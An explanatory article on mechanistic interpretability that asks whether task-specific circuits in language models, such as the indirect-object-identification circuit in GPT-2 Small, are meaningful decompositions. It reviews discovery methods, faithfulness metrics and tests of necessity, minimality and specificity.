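# Whether per-task circuits are a meaningful decomposition of a language model

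## What a task circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small set of a language model's internal parts that together account for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or ending a sentence with the right name. The idea is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, but it produces no record of what each weight does. Many researchers therefore take one behaviour at a time, find the parts it depends on, and try to explain what each part contributes.

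Researchers disagree about whether a task circuit is a real division of the model or a product of how the experimenter defined the behaviour, chose the parts and measured success.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP block then transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

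The components communicate through the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Each component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A head in layer 9 can therefore use the output of a head in layer 2 without any layer in between having to pass it on. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and add their outputs separately.

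This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can take in its output. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards but still the field's favourite to study, has 156 components: 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. There are so many because a head has three separate inputs (two determine where it attends, one determines what it copies from there), and an earlier component can feed each of them. A task circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges. Since every component connects to nearly everything after it, the wiring alone doesn't show where one circuit might end and another begin, so researchers have to draw the boundaries by experiment.

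### Indirect object identification

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small predicts the right name. Their main score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

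The reported circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and its main path has three steps. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other classes, previous-token heads and induction heads, work together to supply the duplicate signal by another route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Eight backup name movers take over the copying when an experimenter switches off the regular name movers.

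The size of this circuit depends on how it is counted. Wang and colleagues put it at 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position. Counted by heads alone, it is 26 of 144, or 18%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the same circuit as 18 heads in six groups, excluding the eight backup heads. The heads also need the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left intact in all their main experiments. When they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

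### From prompts to a ranked list of parts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, working backwards from the output one group of heads at a time. A year later, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the routine that they and others had followed and automated its most laborious stage. Researchers still use this routine, with better scoring.

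Finding a circuit starts with a task, which in practice means a set of prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, a set of contrasting prompts on which it does not, and a score. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and measure how far the model favours verbs that agree with the subject. For IOI, they change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely to come next. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names. Both methods keep the grammar the same, so a part of the model that only handles grammar behaves the same way on both prompts and is left out of the circuit. The resulting circuit accounts for the difference between the two sets of prompts. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability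 methods, the choice of contrasting prompts does much to define the task.

The experimenter also chooses the size of the parts. Most studies use whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but the parts can be single neurons, and a component can be split into separate nodes for each token position.

The next step is ablation, which means switching a part off and measuring how the score changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the part's usual average output, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and instead replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. Another common method is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes in three runs. The researcher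 runs the model on the original prompt, then runs it on the contrasting prompt and stores the internal values, and finally reruns the original prompt with one part's value replaced by the stored one, so that everything downstream is recomputed. If the score falls sharply, the part mattered. The researcher can also restore a single original value in the contrasting run to test whether that part is enough to bring the behaviour back.

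Patching gives exact effects, but it needs a separate run for every part on every prompt, and in GPT-2 Small that means tens of thousands of runs per prompt for the edges alone. Three methods mark the progress on this problem:

- ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts at the output and works back towards the input, tries removing each edge in turn, and leaves out for good any edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.
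- Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once, by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to a very small change there.
- EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages that gradient over several blends of the original and contrasting prompts, because the gradient at the original prompt can be flat even where the full swap has a large effect.

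ACDC's best-known success was on a task called Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall and needed only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. But when Syed and colleagues compared its individual estimates with true patching effects on a task about completing Python documentation, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects about twofold on average. A rough ranking of edges can still be good enough to pick out a circuit. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, across four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, EAP-IG performed best on average.

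All these scores rate parts one at a time, though ACDC partly escapes this by testing each edge with earlier removals in place. Because parts interact, such scores can mislead, and better gradients do not fix this. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in the IOI circuit. Ordinary patching scored the *backup* name movers at 0.74 and the regular ones at only 0.14, because the backups compensate when the regular heads are removed, which hides the loss. Holding parts further downstream at their original values, so that nothing could compensate, reversed the order, with the regular heads at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. The paper's own method, JuntaLearner, learns which *sets* of heads matter jointly. On five tasks in three models, removing its circuits disrupted the target task more than removing those found by EAP-IG.

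The researcher then ranks the parts by score and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Researchers usually rank by absolute value, so that parts that strongly hurt the task can be included too. The cutoff is a judgement. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a circuit that kept 1–2% of the edges (about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 Small) and at least 85% of the model's performance. Each score is an average over all the prompts. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), this averaging assumes that a single mechanism handles every prompt.

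The result is only a list of parts. Researchers run further experiments to learn what the parts do, and these are much less standardized. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested whether name movers copy names. They fed the internal representation of a name through the heads' weights and looked at which tokens the output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Haklay and colleagues have since had an AI agent design and interpret such experiments. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but the underlying model seemed to have memorized at least one of the published circuits, so the agreement is hard to interpret.

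### Faithfulness

The usual test of a finished circuit is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the performance survives. Definitions vary a little, and the one that Mueller and colleagues adopt is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the task score, m(full) is its value for the intact model, m(C) its value with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(empty) its value with every part ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing gets 0, and one that matches the whole model gets 1.

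On the IOI task, the intact model has a logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit falls 0.46 short, at 3.10. If the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0, then m(empty) = 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, which is the 87% that Wang and colleagues report. If the ablated model's logit difference were 1.0 instead, the same circuit would score (3.10 − 1.0) / (3.56 − 1.0) = 0.82. The score therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

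The score can also exceed 1. The IOI circuit contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them may do the task better than the full model. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.00 would score 1.12. That is a good result for someone looking for the parts that help with the task, but someone who wants a faithful picture of the model should count the excess as an error. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary measures, one that rewards high values and one that penalises any distance from 1.

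High faithfulness shows that the circuit can do the task with the rest of the model ablated, but not that the intact model depends on the circuit or that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a score within 0.1 of the full model's, even though it omits heads that the researchers had good evidence the model uses.

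### Two meanings of "circuit"

The term "circuit" predates this procedure and first had a different meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1. Its basic unit was the feature, a direction in a layer's activity that stands for something, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit was a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In one example, the weights between early and later curve detectors are arranged in the shape of a curve, so the later detector responds where many short segments line up. In another, the network processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them into a detector that responds to either. The researchers could work out much of this from the weights. *Zoom In* also proposed a demanding test, that anyone who understands a circuit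 should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

That definition does not involve a task. The curve circuit is part of the network regardless of which image the network is given, and other circuits build on it, including those for circles and spirals. The main difficulty with the definition was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

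Wang and colleagues kept the word "circuit" but used mostly whole attention heads as nodes, which they note are coarser units than features. They also redefined a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour, so the behaviour determines what the circuit includes. Most later work on language models has followed them. Bayat Makou and colleagues make the consequence explicit by treating "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task. They accept that the result varies with the choice of graph, the rule for selecting edges and the measure of faithfulness.

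The dispute over whether circuits divide a model into meaningful pieces is about these task circuits. A task circuit can change when the researcher changes the prompts, the contrast or the score, even if the model doesn't change. A circuit in the older sense can also be wrong, for instance because someone misread a feature, but its weights don't depend on the researcher's prompts.

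## What would make a decomposition meaningful

The statement "the model has a circuit for this task" can express three different claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

- The importance claim is that the circuit's parts matter to the task, so that ablating them does more harm than ablating other parts.
- The mechanism claim is that the circuit is how the model does the task. These parts, in these roles, passing this information to one another, produce the answer.
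- The division claim is that the model as a whole divides into such circuits, so that anyone who collected enough of them would have a description of the model.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. The best example of importance without mechanism is a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated game-console processor that engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In a few other cases, it stopped only one game. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong matters to that game, but it does so by helping to carry out some simple operation such as addition, which the experiment does not show.

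The effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover, because much of the sudden effect comes from disturbing downstream regions. Hu and colleagues therefore want separate experiments to establish whether a part affects a behaviour, what the part does, and how the parts' roles depend on one another.

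A circuit can describe a mechanism correctly without dividing the model into separate parts. The IOI circuit includes induction heads, which researchers first described as continuing repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they help predict "B". Wang and colleagues point out that these heads do something else in the IOI circuit, where later heads use their output to locate the first mention of the repeated name. If the same heads serve several tasks in this way, the published account of the IOI circuit can be right at every step even though the model has no separate IOI section.

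### Eight tests

In the table, C is a circuit, M is the full set of the model's parts, and M∖C is everything outside the circuit. As in the faithfulness formula, m of a set of parts is the task score with all parts outside that set ablated.

| Test | What passing requires | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Without C the model fails: m(M∖C) is far below m(M) | Importance |
| Sufficiency | C does the task alone: m(C) ≈ m(M) | Mechanism |
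| Minimality | C contains nothing that could go without changing m(C) | Mechanism |
| Consistency | The same parts recur across individual prompts of the task | Mechanism |
| Uniqueness | No substantially different circuit passes the same tests | Mechanism |
| Specificity | C matters more to its own task than to other tasks | Division |
| Coverage | Every part of the model belongs to some piece, and the pieces together make up the model | Division |
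| Adding up | Correct descriptions of single cases combine into a correct description of the whole | Division |

Necessity needs a control, since removing almost anything does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablate a random set of parts from outside the circuit, equal in number and type, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

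If the model gets 80% right when intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Like faithfulness, necessity depends on the kind of ablation. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with resampled ones.

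A real mechanism can fail this test. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers if either one succeeds. Each circuit is sufficient and neither is necessary, though the model uses both. They therefore proposed a further test, completeness, which requires the circuit C and the full model M to perform alike after any subset K of the circuit's parts is removed from both. If m measures performance, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every K. The first circuit in the imagined model fails when K is the whole circuit, because nothing is left of it but the full model still has the second. The IOI circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves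 out.

To measure consistency, Li and Subramani find a separate circuit for each prompt by keeping a fixed, top-scoring percentage of the model's parts. The task circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits, such as half. Consistency is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that lies inside the task circuit. To measure specificity, they calculate how much accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit, and subtract the average loss when they ablate other tasks' circuits. This difference, in percentage points, is the specificity gap, and it was often close to zero for circuits made of whole components.

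Whether an explanation is unique depends on the criteria for a valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) defines an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. Common criteria for circuits don't guarantee a unique explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) found two IOI circuits with perfect accuracy and only 4.1% overlap.

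Coverage and adding up concern the whole model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into pieces and make coverage exact by requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights. Adding up is easier to overlook. A researcher could draw a correct circuit for each of a million prompts and still not be able to say anything about the next one. Bushnaq and colleagues address this by requiring that any combination of the pieces a prompt doesn't need can be ablated without changing the output.

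### How six published circuits fared

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned sufficiency, necessity and minimality into statistical tests.

The sufficiency test measured how often the circuit outscored the full model on a prompt. Two equivalent systems should each score higher about half the time, and the test accepted 40% to 60%. The necessity test ablated the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's scores still varied with the intact model's scores from prompt to prompt. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be independent.

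To test minimality, Shi and colleagues first measured how much removing a useless edge typically changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the change, repeating this thousands of times. They called an edge in the original circuit unnecessary if they could reject the hypothesis that removing it had a larger effect than 90% of these removals.

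Shi and colleagues tried the three tests on two synthetic circuits, which other researchers had built into a transformer by compiling a program into its weights, and on four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. Both synthetic circuits passed all three tests. Two of the discovered circuits came from toy transformers. The one for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed the necessity and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

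Some of these failures are more damaging than others. The sufficiency test measures how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest can pass. A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference would probably fail, though it is a good approximation for many purposes. The surplus edges are a bigger problem for the mechanism claim, because a good part of the published Greater-Than circuit isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

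Passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes each test if the data fail to show a fault, which is more likely with fewer data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their sufficiency and necessity tests miss a real fault, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns against treating this kind of pass as proof of equivalence.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, presumably because even a random circuit that large usually misses some crucial edge. So the circuits are far from arbitrary, but such tests are easy to pass. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, all 75 ranked at the top. Necessity scores were odd for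 IOI and Greater-Than, where swapping in values from contrasting prompts throughout the *whole* model did less damage than doing so in the circuit alone. This did not happen when the researchers set values to zero instead.

Later work has tightened these tests. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality:

- quasi-minimal: at least one part is indispensable
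- locally minimal: no single part can go
- subset-minimal: no group of parts can go
- cardinally minimal: no smaller circuit would do

A circuit can meet one of these standards but fail another when some of its parts cancel out. If two parts have equal and opposite effects, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. A search that tries removing one edge at a time will keep both. Hadad and colleagues give algorithms with proofs that the resulting circuits meet some of these standards, though so far they have tested the algorithms on vision models.

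Other researchers have added checks on chance and stability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scan study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. It recommends also running each method on a copy of the network with random weights, because several methods return plausible explanations even for such networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how much a circuit changes when the researcher draws a new sample of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a procedure that is guaranteed to return the same circuit under limited changes to the examples. On an image-recognition task, its circuits from repeated runs overlapped by 97% on average. Stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method can return the same wrong circuit every time.

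### A model with six parts

Each test that Shi and colleagues ran covers one circuit and one task. Even if every circuit passed every test, the division claim would remain open, as a small invented model shows.

The model answers questions about countries. Part a identifies the country in the question, and b retrieves what the model has stored about it. From that, c produces the capital, d the currency and e the language. Part f closes quotation marks. A researcher who studies three tasks finds three circuits:

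- capitals: {a, b, c}
- currencies: {a, b, d}
- languages: {a, b, e}

Suppose the model always answers correctly, and fails completely if any part of the relevant circuit is missing. Each circuit is then necessary, sufficient and minimal. Each is also consistent, because the model uses the same three parts for every prompt of a task, and unique, because no other three parts would work. The importance and mechanism claims are both true.

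The division claim is false. Any two circuits share two of the four parts that appear in either, an overlap of 0.5. Ablating the capitals circuit removes a and b, so it breaks all three tasks. Ablating any of the three circuits lowers accuracy on capitals by 100 points, so the specificity gap is 100 − 100 = 0. Part f is in none of the circuits, and studying more questions about countries would never reveal it.

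A list of the parts with their roles describes this model better than the three circuits do. The list needs six roles and four connections (a to b, and b to each of c, d and e). The circuits need nine roles and six connections, because each one describes a and b again, and they still leave out f. With a hundred such tasks, the circuits would need 300 roles and the list 103. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a formal measure of this kind, which adds the complexity of describing a model's structure to the complexity of explaining its components.

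The parts list also supports better predictions. It implies that ablating c will remove only the capitals ability, and that ablating b will remove all three abilities. A researcher could work this out by comparing the three circuits, so the circuits are useful evidence. But that comparison amounts to writing out every part on the list except f.

In a second hypothetical model, each task has its own copies of a and b. The circuits share no parts, the specificity gap is 100 points, and dividing the model by task describes everything except f well. Yet each circuit gets exactly the same scores for necessity, sufficiency, minimality, consistency and uniqueness as its counterpart in the first model, so only a comparison across tasks can distinguish the two models.

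### Near-decomposability

An older standard for dividing up a complex system comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. His example was a building with outer walls that insulate perfectly, walls between rooms that insulate well, and partitions between each room's cubicles that insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to match one another. In a table of how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, the large numbers form one block per room, and the rest are small or zero.

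In such a system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building will behave.

To apply this standard to a language model, a researcher would measure how strongly each part affects every other part across a wide range of text, and draw boundaries where the effects are weak. A change inside one group should barely affect what the other groups do, which is the nearest equivalent in a transformer to Simon's hours and days. In circuit discovery, the researcher instead picks a task first and groups parts by their effects on the task score. In the six-part model, a boundary around {a, b, c} cuts the links from b to d and e, which are as strong as the links inside the boundary.

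A sparse circuit with 1–2% of a model's edges can recover most of the model's performance on a task. This shows that most edges matter little to that task, but not that the model is nearly decomposable. If each task relies on a different few edges, the model as a whole may have strong interactions everywhere.

Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable because most industries trade heavily with only a few others. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to almost everything and needs separate treatment. The six-part model has a similar structure, with a and b as a shared core and c, d and e as specialists that interact only through it. A language model could likewise have real divisions that don't correspond to tasks.

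Some philosophers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that different decompositions suit different purposes, as biologists study cells for some questions and organs for others, and that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, circuits need not pass the uniqueness test, but they must still support correct predictions. Anyone who treated the three country circuits as separate would wrongly predict that ablating the capitals circuit leaves the model's answers about currencies and languages intact.

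## Who decides what counts as one task

In the six-part model, the tasks came ready-made: capitals, currencies and languages. With a real language model, a researcher has to decide what the tasks are, which gives rise to an argument against task circuits:

1. A researcher finds a circuit relative to some prompts, some contrasting prompts and a score.
2. The researcher chooses all of these.
3. Other choices, just as reasonable, would give other circuits.
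4. Therefore a circuit's boundaries come from the researcher and not from the model.

The first two statements are nearly true by definition. The third has to be tested by experiment, and so far it has held often but not always. Whether the fourth follows is partly a philosophical question.

### How much the researcher chooses

If anything, the argument lists too few choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six decisions in the ablation method alone:

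- the size of the parts
- whether to ablate components, single edges or whole paths from input to output
- what value to put in their place
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a contrasting one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six decisions.

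These decisions greatly changed the score of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which is closer to the original specification, the median score was well over 100%. Swapping in values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position.

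Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real IOI prompts, the second method also gave much higher scores. For a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, presumably because the full model's difference was close to zero.

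Miller and colleagues tested whether the ablation method can change which circuit is *correct*, and not only how a fixed circuit scores. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One attention head needs only positional information from the input, and this information is the same for every string. Replacing the value on the edge that carries it with the value from another string therefore changes nothing, which implies that the edge is not part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero removes the positional information and breaks the program, so under this method the edge is part of the circuit.

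Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery algorithms, all of which relied on swapped-in values, and treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer. None of the algorithms fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to rate edges and compared all three with the other circuit, and every one got a perfect result. They conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task". On IOI, averaging over other sentences of the same form tests only for the parts that pick the name, while setting values to zero also tests for the parts that establish that a name should come next.

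This supports the third statement in the argument, but it is fairly harmless, because both circuits are correct about the compiled program. One contains everything the program needs, and the other contains only the parts that carry information that differs between strings. If a researcher reports the ablation method, readers can tell which question the circuit answers. The choice of prompts is more troublesome, because a researcher can mix two questions without noticing.

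### Two tasks in one circuit

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when someone draws the boundary of a task in plainly the wrong place. They used four tasks:

- IOI
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names
- entity binding, in which the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains

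The model's abilities limit which tasks a researcher can choose. GPT-2 Small got none of the addition problems right, so it had no addition behaviour for a circuit to explain, and Rai and colleagues left it out of that part of the study.

For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on an even mixture of the same total size. They kept the top 5% of edges each time and measured faithfulness on new prompts. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

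| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means that the circuit did worse than the fully ablated model. Each task's own circuit is therefore close to useless for the other task, yet one circuit from the mixture handles both. Someone who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that this circuit covers two tasks. Its edges make it look like two circuits put together, with some shared parts. Of these edges, 15% are shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

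Across ten such pairs in three models, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task in their pair, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on a mixture of 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence completion prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone.

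Rai and colleagues saw the effect in only seven of nine pairs when they used the cruder method, EAP. One exception was the pair in the table, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The circuits also had plenty of room for two mechanisms, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000. A tighter limit on circuit size might expose some mixtures.

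Still, the experiment shows that a high faithfulness score is no evidence that the prompts belong together. The usual averaging over prompts doesn't show whether the model uses the same edges for each one.

### One task, several circuits

Nobody would study addition and boxes as one task. It matters more whether the tasks researchers do study are also mixtures. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that few earlier studies had tested circuits on prompts in a different format from those used to find them, and that these tests were often limited.

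Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For IOI, these included sentences with three people instead of two, sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y", and sentences in the passive voice. In the passive variant, Mary and John go to the store and John is given a drink by someone. The right answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver instead of the recipient. Rai and colleagues judged this to be the same task, but another researcher might not.

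They then compared pairs of variants that differ in one respect. For variants i and j, with circuits Cᵢ and Cⱼ found separately, they calculated

shortfall(i→j) = faithfulness of Cⱼ on j − faithfulness of Cᵢ on j

The transfer from i to j fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise floor, which is how much a circuit's score could plausibly change if only the sample of test prompts changed. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. If the three-person IOI circuit scores 0.92 on three-person prompts and the two-person circuit scores 0.80 on them, the shortfall is 12 points, so the transfer fails at the median floor.

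| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, so different prompts for the "same" task often give circuits that can't replace each other. It is less clear that these circuits reveal different mechanisms, because when transfer works only one way, one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on a group of three-number sums also handled two-number sums, but the two-number circuit did not handle the three-number sums.

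There are two other reasons for caution. The noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit, and a different sample of those could also have produced a somewhat different circuit. Also, about three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, and nearly all of those compare prompts that differ in the number of boxes or in which box the question is about.

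The results for box position don't suggest a neat division into two mechanisms, so anyone who wanted to make one would have to choose where to put the boundary. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, but the circuits changed gradually from one position to the next. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and last positions.

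The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms within a task, but even their circuits had a median overlap of 0.45, and circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, so changing the prompts does not always produce a new circuit.

### Families of IOI prompts

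A researcher can avoid averaging over prompts by finding a separate circuit for each one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no contrasting prompts. The argument's first statement therefore isn't quite true of every method. The researcher still supplies the prompt, the answer to trace and a threshold.

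ACC++ works backwards from the answer. When an important head attends from one token to another, the method splits the residual stream there into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output into the directions that affect this head's attention. It removes these pieces one by one, most influential first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend where it did. The method then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

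Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders. In one order, the right answer comes first, as in the standard example ("When Mary and John went"), and in the other it comes second ("When John and Mary went"). They grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts formed two clean groups, one for each name order, and the wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

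The two families in GPT-2 Small share many signals, but one name-mover head receives very different ones. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", which causes the name mover to attend to it. When the right name comes first, that signal doesn't apply, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed a test of whether their description fitted better than chance. ACC++ also can't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

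Other studies point to the same split. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between the circuits for the two name orders, which earlier IOI research had treated alike. Miller and colleagues found that the original IOI circuit was consistently more faithful on prompts with the correct name second.

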